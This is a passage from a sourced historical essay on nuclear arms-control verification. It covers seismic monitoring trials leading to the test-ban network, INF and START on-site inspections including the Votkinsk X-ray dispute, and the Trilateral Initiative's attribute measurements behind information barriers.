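In August 1986, a few weeks after American seismologists began recording in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union proposed exchanging waveforms. The Group of Scientific Experts agreed in 1987 to a second test that would include them, and this time it rehearsed thoroughly. According to its 1991 report, a communications trial in October and November 1990 helped sort out practical problems.

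An analyst at the data centre can use a waveform to check a station's reading and look for signals that the station missed. The centres found several hundred new signals this way, and their depth estimates improved. Communications were also far better than in 1984, and fewer than 2 per cent of some 36,000 messages had format errors. The national centres sent a total of about 500 megabytes. Today's network collects that much in about 20 minutes, based on Console's figure of 36 gigabytes a day.

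The event lists were still disappointing. The centres left more than half of the reported signals unmatched to any event. They were supposed to issue final bulletins within seven days but usually took one or two days longer, and in a few cases more than two weeks. Most large earthquakes occur at the boundaries between tectonic plates, but the centres placed many elsewhere, which suggested that the locations were wrong. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, so the network could detect smaller events in some regions than in others. Ringdal (1991), a Norwegian seismologist and the group's scientific secretary, found that these differences were large. The network recorded a great many European quarry blasts but had sparse coverage of Africa and South America.

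A large earthquake in the Caucasus on 29 April 1991 provided an independent check on the trial network. Soviet seismologists later catalogued 115 shocks from that day. Ringdal (1992) found that the data centre in Stockholm had reported 63 of them and the one in Washington 57, while the monthly list of the US National Earthquake Information Center had 35. The trial network had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a shock of about magnitude 4.0, while the American list reached that rate at about magnitude 4.6. The network did well by the standards of the time, although it missed about half the shocks. Aftershocks are hard to tell apart because their signals overlap, but detecting them matters because of the old worry that a state could hide a test behind an earthquake.

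### 1995: continuous data and one centre

The seismologists redesigned the system in 1994. They replaced the competing centres with a single one in Arlington, Virginia, and planned for about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. The new procedure had four steps:

1. Primary stations send their complete recordings to the centre all the time.
2. Computers at the centre search the recordings for signals and group them into possible events.
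3. The centre requests recordings from auxiliary stations near each event, to improve its location.
4. Analysts correct the results and publish a daily bulletin, while national centres can obtain the data and check the work.

Using a single centre removed the need to reconcile four sets of results. Continuous recording also left less to the host's discretion. In 1984, a country could have hidden an explosion by leaving the signal out of its message. With continuous recording, it would have to falsify the data or interrupt the recording, which would leave a gap. Falsification was still possible, and after 18 months of operation the group recommended procedures to authenticate the data. It also worried about the security and reliability of the internet, which the centre was using to reach some auxiliary stations.

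The centre ran with only minor interruptions, and its bulletins improved steadily. To limit false events, it listed an event only if three or more primary stations had recorded clear arrivals. Mykkeltveit (1995) examined what this rule left out. At one Norwegian array, experienced analysts had identified 207 events that were missing from the bulletin, and they believed all of them were real. Only 11 of these appeared in the standard American bulletin. But locations estimated from one array could be wrong by several hundred kilometres, so relaxing the rule would have produced many reports that were hard to investigate.

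The trial was still running when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The network recorded India's explosions on 11 May and Pakistan's later ones. It recorded nothing from two further tests, both below a kiloton, that India reported conducting on 13 May. Either the network missed them or they were much smaller than India said.

### The handover to the International Monitoring System

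Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva in 1994. Under the mandate, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, delegates were to take the group's work into account, and the draft treaty adopted the group's basic design. By August 1996, 32 of the 50 primary seismic stations planned for the new International Monitoring System and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones were taking part in the trial. The United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty that September.

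The group recommended that the third test continue until a permanent organisation could take over, and began to retire trial stations that were not part of the treaty network. The Arlington centre operated until February 2000. Engineers moved its software to Vienna in a series of releases that ended in early 2002, and many of the group's members joined the new organisation's staff or its verification committee. States never had to abandon a working trial and start again, which is probably a large part of why this pilot survived.

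The treaty provides for 321 stations in four networks: seismic, infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide. Infrasound stations detect low-frequency sound from explosions in the air, and hydroacoustic stations detect explosions in the oceans. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases, the only evidence that can prove an explosion was nuclear. In a 2025 conference poster, Villagran counts 45 of 50 primary seismic stations as certified, along with 110 of 120 auxiliary seismic stations and 54 of 60 infrasound stations.

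Monitors also have to locate an event precisely enough for an on-site inspection. The treaty limits the inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres, so a larger location error could send inspectors to the wrong place. Ringdal reported that from 1999 a group of experts planned a worldwide calibration that used chemical explosions and well-located earthquakes to correct the travel-time tables. NORSAR, the Norwegian institute where he worked, credits related work by specialists from about 20 countries for the calibration's success.

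### Detection thresholds and North Korea's tests

In 2002 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the completed network would reliably detect and identify an explosion of 0.1 kilotons in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North America or North Africa. Hafemeister (2007), in *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat*, reviewed later advances, including the use of arrays and a technique that searches for signals resembling those of known events. However, Kvaerna, Sudakov and colleagues point out that the detection threshold can change significantly when stations are noisy, a large earthquake occurs or a key station fails.

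Since the system moved to Vienna, the only confirmed nuclear tests have been North Korea's six, and the treaty's seismic stations detected all of them.

| Test | Approximate magnitude | Radioactive gas at treaty stations |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan about eight weeks later |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | No conclusive detection |
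| September 2016 | 5.1 | No conclusive detection |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | No conclusive detection |

The detection of North Korea's 2006 test was impressive because the explosion was probably below one kiloton and many stations were still unfinished. Radioactive gases were a much less dependable sign than seismic signals. A well-sealed test may release almost nothing, and the wind has to carry whatever escapes to a station before it decays. North Korea announced its tests and held them all at one site, so detecting them is weak evidence of how the network would perform against a state that was trying to hide a test.

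### Practising on-site inspections

If the network records a suspicious event, the treaty allows up to 40 inspectors to search for evidence in an area twice the size that the United States proposed in 1963. They should arrive within six days of a request, because some of the evidence disappears quickly. Aftershocks die away, and half of any xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, decays every five days. Under the managed access rules, the host can close off sensitive places of up to four square kilometres each, and 50 square kilometres in total.

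The treaty's organisation held its first full rehearsal in September 2008 at the old Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. About 40 inspectors with about 50 tonnes of equipment searched for signs of a fictional test. The exercise exposed gaps in equipment, training and field procedures, and the organisation spent several years working on them. It then held smaller exercises in Austria and Hungary before a second full rehearsal near the Dead Sea in Jordan, in November and December 2014.

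The Jordan exercise lasted five weeks and involved about 200 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty permits, including flights over the area, aftershock monitoring and sampling for radioactive gases, but they did not drill. The exercise was much closer to a complete inspection than the one in 2008, and it showed that an international team could bring its instruments to a remote area and use them together within the treaty's time limits.

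Neither exercise could show how often inspectors would find a real secret test. Nobody had set off a nuclear explosion for the exercises, so the organisers had to invent a scenario and supply much of the evidence. The people playing the host state argued over access because their roles required it, but the real hosts, Kazakhstan and Jordan, had invited the inspectors and wanted the exercises to succeed.

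### Operating before the treaty is in force

The treaty will enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so nine of the 44 ratifications are now missing, including those of the United States and China. Woo and Hoell, in *Leveraging the CTBT's verification provisions for promoting entry-into-force*, note that doubts about verification were central to the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999. Most of the monitoring network did not exist then. The network has since resolved many of those doubts, but the Senate has not voted again.

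The network can run before the treaty takes effect because the treaty requires verification to be ready on that day. In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission to build the system and operate it provisionally. They pay for the system, host its stations and receive its data. The Vienna centre reports events and flags those that look natural, but each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The data also have other uses, which may help sustain funding. A founding staff member recalls in the anniversary book of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) that the organisation later contributed to tsunami warnings.

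This arrangement leaves the obligations weaker than the treaty intends. In August 2019, an explosion involving a radioactive source killed people at a Russian missile range, and several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data within days. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending data was voluntary. States also cannot yet request on-site inspections. Under the treaty, 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve an inspection. Corden notes that a government could support its request with evidence from its own satellites and sensors. Nobody knows whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a nuclear power, or whether that power would let the inspectors in. The International Group on Global Security's *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* discusses provisional application, which would let willing states apply parts of the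 treaty early but could not bind a state that refused.

### Very small tests and the 2026 Nevada explosion

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but any monitoring network has a lower limit on what it can detect. Recent disputes concern alleged tests that a network could miss. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, a collection of articles and podcasts, traces these disputes from 2019, when at least part of the US intelligence community concluded that Russia was conducting very low-yield tests. In 2020, press reports said that China might be doing the same, which went somewhat further than the State Department report they were based on. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China outright of conducting tests, including one on 22 June 2020 that was muffled by an underground chamber. China called the charge "entirely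 unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

The 1966 experiment in Mississippi suggests why such a charge is hard to settle. The chamber there muffled the seismic signal by a factor of 70, which would bring a test of up to 7 kilotons below the network's 100-tonne threshold. The National Academy of Sciences put the practical limit at one or two kilotons, because a larger test needs a larger chamber and the tester must also contain the radioactive gases. Even within that limit, a chamber could hide the tests that Washington alleges, and inspectors cannot visit the Chinese site.

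On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) said the experiment was meant to improve American detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, especially those muffled by a chamber. Researchers recorded the explosion with seismometers, accelerometers, and infrasound and electromagnetic sensors. They also released tracers and sampled for them, presumably to learn how gas from a hidden test might escape. Because the researchers know the explosion's size, place and time, which are uncertain for an alleged foreign test, the data should help to correct analysts' models. NNSA's announcement did not include the size of the charge or any results. Unlike the Geneva group's tests, this was one country's experiment for its own detection system, and it will help other governments judge the accusation against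 China only if the United States shares the data.

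## Trial inspections for the missile treaties, 1988–1994

The seismologists in Geneva practised for two decades before there was a test-ban treaty to verify, but missile inspectors had about six months to prepare. On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required their countries to destroy within three years all 2,692 of their ground-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 1 July 1988, each side's inspectors could enter the other's bases to count the missiles, which neither country had allowed before.

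### Practising at home

The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988. Its director, General Roland Lajoie, ordered practice inspections at all 31 American sites listed in the treaty, starting on 7 April at Greenham Common in England. Two of his senior officers wanted to postpone them, partly because several team leaders were unavailable. Lajoie refused because the Senate might approve the treaty within weeks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*, the Americans playing the inspectors spoke Russian and used the treaty's site diagrams. They usually inspected each site twice, and exercise controllers criticised their work.

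The exercises mostly tested logistics. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reported that the hosts would have 16 hours' notice that a Soviet team was coming, and nine hours to deliver it to a site once its leader had named one. Commercial flights were too slow, and leasing aircraft would have cost over $50 million a year, so the Air Force flew the teams. Robert Yablonski, who escorted many of the first Soviet teams, thought it was in America's interest to make its mistakes before the real inspections began. He also learned that the new agency owned almost nothing and had to persuade air bases, army depots and private companies to do what the treaty required.

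Soviet inspectors practised at their own sites too. These exercises rehearsed procedure, and the American account mentions no hidden missiles for the inspectors to find. Unlike Field Test 34, the exercises could not show how often inspectors would miss a violation.

### The first sixty days

In July and August 1988, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams carried out 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Each team of ten had 24 hours to check a site against the numbers declared under the treaty. The two sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

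Inspectors also had to recognise what they were counting. Each government had declared the weight and dimensions of its missiles, but neither accepted the other's figures without checking them. In May 1988 the two foreign ministers agreed that one team from each side would take its own measurements. The American team visited six sites where the Soviet Union would destroy its missiles, randomly picked one missile, one launcher and one piece of equipment of each type, and measured them. Later American inspectors used these measurements as their standard. If the Soviet declarations had given false dimensions, this cheap check would probably have exposed them.

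Tamara McKenna, an American interpreter, had taken part in two practice inspections but was still very apprehensive about the real ones. She expected the Soviet hosts to be more formal than they were, and they made a special effort to show the inspectors everything. Fatigue was a bigger problem, since some inspectors were away from home for two or three months.

### The gates of Votkinsk and Magna

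Counting missiles at bases would not reveal whether a factory was still making them. Even so, in August 1987 the United States withdrew its demand to monitor missile factories continuously. The idea returned late in the negotiations, when the Soviet delegation disclosed that the Soviet Union would keep assembling a legal missile that looked much like a banned one.

The INF Treaty banned the two-stage SS-20 missile but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had three stages. According to an official history from the On-Site Inspection Agency (2019), their first stages were similar, and the missiles left the factory at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, in similar canisters on similar railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canisters, where the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.

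The treaty therefore let up to 30 Americans live at Votkinsk and watch the factory gate around the clock for up to 13 years, without going inside. The Soviet Union received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The table combines the official history and a Los Angeles Times report (1989).

| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop SS-20s leaving disguised as SS-25s | To stop Pershing II rocket stages leaving |
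| First team, 2 July 1988 | 24 Americans | 22 Soviet inspectors |
| Perimeter to patrol | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km |
| Television cameras, mid-1989 | 28 | 4 |
| Tool for measuring vehicles | Infrared scanner and computer | Striped pole |
| X-ray scanner | In use from March 1990 | None, by Soviet choice |

Eight times a year, the Americans could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. If Votkinsk had shipped 50 missiles in a year and one had been a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had only a 16 per cent chance of finding it. This helps explain why the Americans also wanted to X-ray every railcar that might contain a banned missile.

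### The dispute over the X-ray scanner

The American scanner, CargoScan, could measure the second stage of a missile inside its canister. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices during the treaty talks, and a Soviet delegation had examined a full-scale model in New Mexico in April 1988. Installation was still slow, because Soviet engineers had to put up the building and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents and operating procedures. The X-ray source did not arrive until January 1990, so for more than a year and a half the inspectors lacked the instrument their government considered essential.

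In late February, Soviet officials objected to how the scanner stored data on magnetic tape, to the joint operating procedures and to the X-ray safety rules. The American site commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and a later agreement already authorised the scanner. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. Peterson asked to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound while their governments discussed the dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

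On 9 March the Soviet officials took the railcar away without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, took photographs and had the canister opened for inspection. Two more missiles left later that day after only a manual inspection. The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, who agreed after five days on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could measure. The scanner was working by the end of the month. Lifflander (2015) describes the episode as a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

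The Soviet objections were largely about certification. An X-ray good enough to measure a rocket stage might reveal other things about one of the country's newest missiles, and a tape can be copied. The two sides had agreed in writing on the scanner's requirements in December 1989, but they first tested those arrangements on a live missile on its way to a military unit. A joint trial with an empty canister might have revealed the same objections when less was at stake.

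### Trying out measures before signature

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty. Once the INF Treaty had banned a type of missile, finding a single one would prove a violation. START would let both sides keep thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so inspectors would have to tell legal ones from illegal ones and check the totals.

This time the governments arranged trials before they had a treaty. In September 1989, Baker and Shevardnadze met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and concluded the *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures*. According to its full title, the measures would be carried out "pending the conclusion" of START. They also signed an agreement to give each other advance notice of major strategic exercises, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis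 of the Related Agreements*. The presidents signed START on 31 July 1991, so negotiators had almost two years to change the text if a method failed.

On the day they signed the treaty, the two governments agreed to exhibit their strategic weapons to each other before it took effect. Under the text published by the U.S. Department of State (1991), information from these early exhibitions would remain valid once the treaty was in force. Data from a trial could thus count under the treaty itself, much as the Geneva group's last seismic test grew into a permanent network.

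American bases also held mock inspections. Shortly before START inspections began in March 1995, General Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency said Russian teams would visit 38 American facilities, some of which had until recently been completely closed to ordinary Americans and foreign visitors. When the mock inspections began a couple of years earlier, visiting a submarine facility was new even for the American Army and Air Force.

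### Counting warheads under covers

START limited warheads as well as missiles, and a large missile could carry ten or more. A memoir in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* contains the complaint that on this point "the Soviets were asking us to trust them." The treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads and let inspectors check that individual missiles carried no more than that. Each side could make up to ten of these inspections a year (Thomson 1992, *The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty and Its Verification*).

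By 1992 the two sides had negotiated and demonstrated a purely visual method, according to Abe (1994), in *Reentry Vehicle On-Site Inspection Technology Study*. Inspectors counted re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. A count went roughly like this:

1. The inspectors chose a missile at a declared base.
2. The host exposed the missile's front section, but could first put covers over the re-entry vehicles to hide details of their design.
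3. The inspectors counted the covered shapes. The covers had to leave them distinct enough to count.
4. If the inspectors saw something else that might be a re-entry vehicle, the host had to satisfy them that it was not.

If the treaty assigned ten warheads to a missile and the inspectors saw eleven bulky objects under covers, the host could say that one was a piece of equipment, but it would have to demonstrate this. American officials later maintained that the treaty did not require the host to follow any specific procedure for doing so. This let the host protect its secrets, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a demonstration was convincing.

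The method could not show whether a re-entry vehicle contained a nuclear warhead. This mattered little, since the treaty limited how many re-entry vehicles a missile carried and counted empty ones too.

Ten inspections a year were also a small sample. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 2,297 long-range missiles on land and on submarines. If it had overloaded one in ten, ten random inspections would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it had overloaded one in 50, or about 46 missiles, the chance would have been 18 per cent in the first year and 64 per cent over five years. These figures assume that inspectors never miscount. The treaty also could not prevent a country from adding warheads later. A country could legally put fewer warheads on a missile than the missile could carry, store the spares, and load them again if it abandoned the treaty.

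Abe's study team, working for the Pentagon, looked for an alternative to visual inspection, which seemed expensive, intrusive and disruptive. It considered radiation detectors, acoustic techniques and gravity measurements. None was likely to be cheaper, and none was clearly less intrusive or disruptive. Radiation detectors could in principle count actual nuclear warheads, but nobody had tested any instrument well enough to know how often it would be wrong or how easily a host could fool it. The team recommended more modelling and experiments before anyone built hardware.

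### Tags for missiles

American negotiators had also hoped to give each legal missile a tag that nobody could copy or move to another missile. A single untagged missile, found anywhere by inspectors or spies, would then be evidence of cheating. *Tagging RDT&E* (Hill, Dreasei and colleagues, 1994) reports that the United States demonstrated a leading candidate for the tag to the Soviet delegation in 1989.

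The reflective particle tag was a patch of clear plastic full of tiny, shiny iron oxide crystals. The crystals settled at random angles, so no two patches reflected light the same way. A reading device lit the patch from 20 directions, recorded an image each time, and later compared a new set of images with the originals. A close match meant it was the same tag. A forger would have had to reproduce the position and angle of a great many crystals.

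Engineers tested several other ideas. An ultrasonic reader that looked for natural irregularities in a missile's casing seldom mistook one sample for another, but it too often failed to recognise a spot it had already read, because small changes in the scanner's position altered the reading. In the field, such a failure could have led to a false accusation over a legal missile. The signals from tags made of electronic diodes varied too much with temperature.

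The reflective tag did best. The contractor built ten prototype systems, and the tag had its first operational test in November 1990. An improved version, which was easier to apply and harder to tamper with, was tested in April 1992, nine months after the presidents signed START. The treaty used serial numbers instead of reflective tags. The Pentagon put the prototypes into storage, although Hill and colleagues thought they needed only minor changes for field use. By then, the ceiling on the development contract had risen from $3.9 million to $11 million.

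The negotiations may have ended before the engineers finished their work. A serial number is much easier to forge than a patch of crystals, but it required no new equipment on either side's missiles.

### What changed and what it cost

The INF inspections produced the clearest changes. In December 1989, after 18 months of inspections at the two factories, the governments signed a Memorandum of Agreement that rewrote the rules for almost every part of the factory inspectors' work, including patrols, measurements, radios and the installation of the scanner. At Magna, it also lowered the minimum length for inspecting a rocket stage or other cargo from 3.68 to 3.25 metres. START negotiators followed the inspections closely. General Vladimir Medvedev, who ran the Soviet inspection agency, predicted that START would build on them, saying, "The tracks are already made," according to the Federation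 of American Scientists.

START had twelve types of on-site inspection and kept continuous monitoring at factories that made mobile missiles. Under its rules for shrouded objects, inspectors used agreed size limits to decide whether a covered object or container was relevant, a form of managed access that the INF teams had already practised with tape measures.

In 1988 senior American officials told the Senate that START would probably need inspections "anytime, anywhere". The idea became less attractive when the government considered what Soviet inspectors might see under the same rule. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990) called unlimited inspections impractical, and the final treaty allowed suspect-site inspections at only three places on each side.

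The host bore much of the expense, mainly to protect secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment put the American agency's direct spending on INF inspections at about $40 million a year. Preparing tens of sites for START might cost a few hundred million dollars, but preparing many hundreds could cost tens of billions. The plant at Magna needed a double fence two miles long, a new road and security training for its staff, and 400 to 500 vehicles a week had to pass the Soviet inspectors. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the National Reconnaissance Office planned to move secret payloads to buildings closed to inspectors, or shut them inside their aircraft, whenever it learned of an upcoming inspection.

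### What if the missiles were somewhere else?

Sceptics thought this practice addressed the wrong problem. In *The Verification Issue*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) argued that inspecting a missile plant would be "marginally helpful at best" if the Soviet Union had a secret one elsewhere. An SS-20 was 17 metres long and could fit in a tunnel or a moderately large building, and a missile factory could look like any other factory. Dewey thought a right to visit any suspicious site would only partly solve this. He conceded that cheating would be easier to recognise under a ban on a whole class of missiles, which the INF Treaty imposed, than under a reduction.

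The Office of Technology Assessment replied, in effect, that no single method had to find the missiles. A useful secret force needs factories, storage, maintenance, crews and exercises. If inspectors regularly visit the declared sites, a cheating state has to do all of this somewhere else, where satellites, intercepted communications or informants may reveal it. The state also cannot know which of these activities the other side is watching. This is a good argument that a large secret force would be hard to hide, but the office admitted it could not calculate how likely the whole system was to detect a given violation.

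In March 1990 the sceptics got a real example when East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty was eliminating. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Moscow had not declared any of them and said it had transferred them before the treaty. American teams had inspected declared sites in East Germany and Czechoslovakia two years earlier without finding them. The case shows that a successful baseline inspection could miss entire units, but the numbers were too small to show that a major violation would also have escaped notice.

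### From START to the end of inspections

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001, after 13 years. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. Mayhew and colleagues note that the two sides' joint commission had failed to resolve the dispute. Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START until that treaty expired in 2009.

New START, which took effect in 2011, did not include permanent monitoring at missile factories, but inspectors still counted warheads, and did so more exactly. The inspected country had to declare how many warheads each deployed missile actually carried, and inspectors checked that number instead of a maximum for the missile type. Defense One (2020) described the inspections as a rigorous sample in which any weapon limited by the treaty could be checked.

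Both countries paused inspections that spring because of the coronavirus pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended them, saying that the United States wanted access to Russian sites while denying Russians access to American ones. Ritter (2022), who had served on the first American team at Votkinsk, thought arms control was "on life support". Russia suspended its participation in the treaty itself in February 2023.

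New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The United States and Russia still have their satellites and other national technical means. Older agreements on giving notice of missile launches and major exercises, including the one signed at Jackson Hole, do not depend on New START. But none of these lets either country look under the nose cones of the other's missiles to count warheads. Neither could do so in the 1970s, when, as Dewey pointed out, arms agreements counted launchers instead because Moscow refused the necessary inspections.

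## Measuring secret warhead components: the Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002

START inspectors counted covered re-entry vehicles without learning whether any of them held a nuclear warhead, and the treaty did not require the United States or Russia to destroy the warheads they removed. By the mid-1990s both countries were dismantling warheads anyway and needed somewhere to put the plutonium. In September 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a study of how the agency could confirm that a sealed container held weapon plutonium without learning how the weapon was designed. The three parties held 98 joint events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a conference summary.

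Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure nuclear material in full and take samples. They could not do this with a warhead's plutonium pit, because its exact mass and composition are secret. Since IAEA inspectors come from many countries, a leak might also have broken the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire the bomb. The United States and Russia could have avoided the problem by first converting the pits into unclassified forms. But Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that the agency might then wait decades for the material.

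The parties had to decide how much to prove. As Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative*, they considered accepting only unclassified material, confirming that each object was a warhead or component of a particular model, and following warheads from the moment crews took them off their missiles. They settled on a middle option in which the IAEA would accept secret components but would not try to establish that they came from warheads. This avoided having to tell a real weapon from a fake, which most inspectors in Field Test 34 had failed to do. In return, a host could never take the material back for weapons. By contrast, the United States could withdraw at will the two tonnes of plutonium it had put under IAEA safeguards in 1993.

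The working group also adopted an informal working assumption that the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could signal a strategic change. If 1 per cent of the containers in a large store were fakes, inspectors would have to test about 300 at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, even with an error-free instrument.

### Three questions about a container

The experts first looked for an instrument that could measure a component freely but was physically incapable of picking up secrets. They found none. They decided instead to make a full measurement out of sight and release only the answers to three yes-or-no questions, a method called attribute measurement:

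1. Is there plutonium in the container? Software looks for plutonium's gamma-ray lines in the readings from a germanium detector, like the one the Americans used on the *Slava*.
2. Is it weapons-grade? The software compares lines from two isotopes, plutonium-240 and plutonium-239. The container passes if the ratio of the first to the second is below 0.1, which is true of the plutonium in both countries' weapons.
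3. Is there enough of it? Plutonium-240 releases several neutrons at once each time a nucleus splits. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in groups, and software uses this to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. It then works out the total mass and compares it with an agreed minimum.

The third answer depends on the second. If $m_{240}$ is the mass of plutonium-240, $r$ is the isotope ratio and the other isotopes are negligible, the total mass is

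$$M = m_{240}\left(1 + \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

Two sources that Russian scientists later made for testing show why the neutron count is not enough. One contained 1 kilogram of plutonium with a ratio of 0.25, and the other contained 2 kilograms with a ratio of 0.10. Both contained about 170 grams of plutonium-240, so an inspector with only a neutron counter could easily have confused them.

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) gives the ratio limit of 0.1 but reports that the parties had not yet agreed on a minimum mass, which would probably vary from one store to another. An American demonstration in 2000 used 500 grams, and the Russian-built instrument used 2 kilograms. A low minimum reveals little about a design, but it makes cheating easier. American officials have declassified the statement that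 4 kilograms of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. A host could remove almost half of a 4-kilogram component and still pass the Russian test, or almost seven eighths and still pass the American one.

### Matching against a reference warhead

Another way to check a component is to compare it with one that both sides believe is real. An instrument records the reference item's radiation "fingerprint", called a template, and then checks whether other objects match it. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) report in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a system from Sandia National Laboratories needs only 16 numbers for a template. The system grew out of an earlier one that had confirmed the identity of plutonium pits in containers at the Pantex weapons plant since 1994.

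In *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, Yan and Glaser describe a blind test in which an Oak Ridge instrument correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. They report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. A fake has to match the whole template, whereas any 2-kilogram lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass the three attribute tests.

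But if the reference item is a fake, every copy of it will pass. Inspectors could address this by choosing the reference at random from missiles on active duty, where a host is unlikely to keep dummies. That would have required access to deployed weapons, which the Trilateral Initiative did not seek. Somebody also has to store the secret fingerprint between visits so that the inspectors can't read it and the host can't change it. Checking attributes requires no stored secrets, and inspectors can use the same thresholds for components of many different designs. By the late 1990s most American and Russian research had moved from templates to attributes, partly because the two countries had not resolved these secrecy concerns.

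### Inside the information barrier

Both methods need an information barrier. MacArthur's *Information Barriers* (2000) compares it to a series of nested shells around the secret data. The instrument designed for the Trilateral Initiative was called the AVNG (attribute verification system using neutrons and gamma rays). MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2001), in *The Effects of Information Barrier Requirements on the Trilateral Initiative*, explain which side cared most about each of its parts.

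| Part | What it does | Matters most to |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded cabinets and cables | Keep stray electronic signals from getting in or out | Host |
| Threshold comparison | Turns the measured mass and ratio into yes-or-no answers | Host |
| Output barrier | Lets only those answers reach a panel of red and green lights | Host |
| Security watchdog | Cuts the power if anyone opens a door during a secret measurement | Host |
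| Input barrier | Lets the host start a measurement but send no other instructions | Inspecting party |
| Analysis computers and software | Calculate the mass and the isotope ratio | Inspecting party |
| Inner enclosures with the inspecting party's seals | Show whether anyone has tampered with the computers | Inspecting party |

The computers had no hard drives. They held secret data only in memory that lost its contents when the power failed, and their programs were stored on chips that nobody could rewrite. Operators used a few switches instead of a keyboard.

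The instrument also had two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure an unclassified sample and see the full gamma-ray spectrum and the calculated mass on a monitor. In secure mode, operators removed the monitor and closed the doors, and everyone saw only the lights. Inspectors were supposed to trust the instrument in secure mode because of what they had seen in open mode, so they needed to know that it worked the same way in both.

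### A computer that only one side has handled

If the IAEA supplied the computer that calculates the mass, the host's security officers would examine it using undisclosed methods before allowing it near a pit. Mayhew (2021) notes in *Verification Is Possible* that if they rejected it, they might neither explain why nor return it. If they accepted it, the agency would have to rely on a machine that the host had examined in private, and could not easily rule out that the host had added a few lines of code to turn every light green. If the host supplied the computer, the agency would have the same doubt from the start. MacArthur and colleagues thought it would be relatively easy to hide extra code in large, complex analysis programs.

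Inspectors normally settle such doubts by testing an instrument on samples they have checked themselves. The best samples here would have been the secret components, but inspectors could not check those, so they had to use unclassified plutonium that might be quite different. In late 2001 Shea expected each country to build the instruments it would use and its officials to certify them, and he called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The working group agreed that all three parties should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the project ended before they could find out whether that was enough.

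The engineers who completed the AVNG tried to solve part of the problem with two computers. One received signals showing whether the item was secret and controlled what the instrument displayed. The other made the measurements and calculations. Data could flow only from the measuring computer to the controlling one, so the measuring computer received no signal showing which mode the instrument was in. This made it harder for a host to write a program that gave correct results only in open mode. A host might still have written one that identified the few known test sources by their radiation, reported them correctly and passed everything else. In *AVNG Authentication Features* (2010), Thron, MacArthur and colleagues acknowledge that authentication will generally not produce absolute confidence, and recommend many overlapping checks.

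### The American demonstrations

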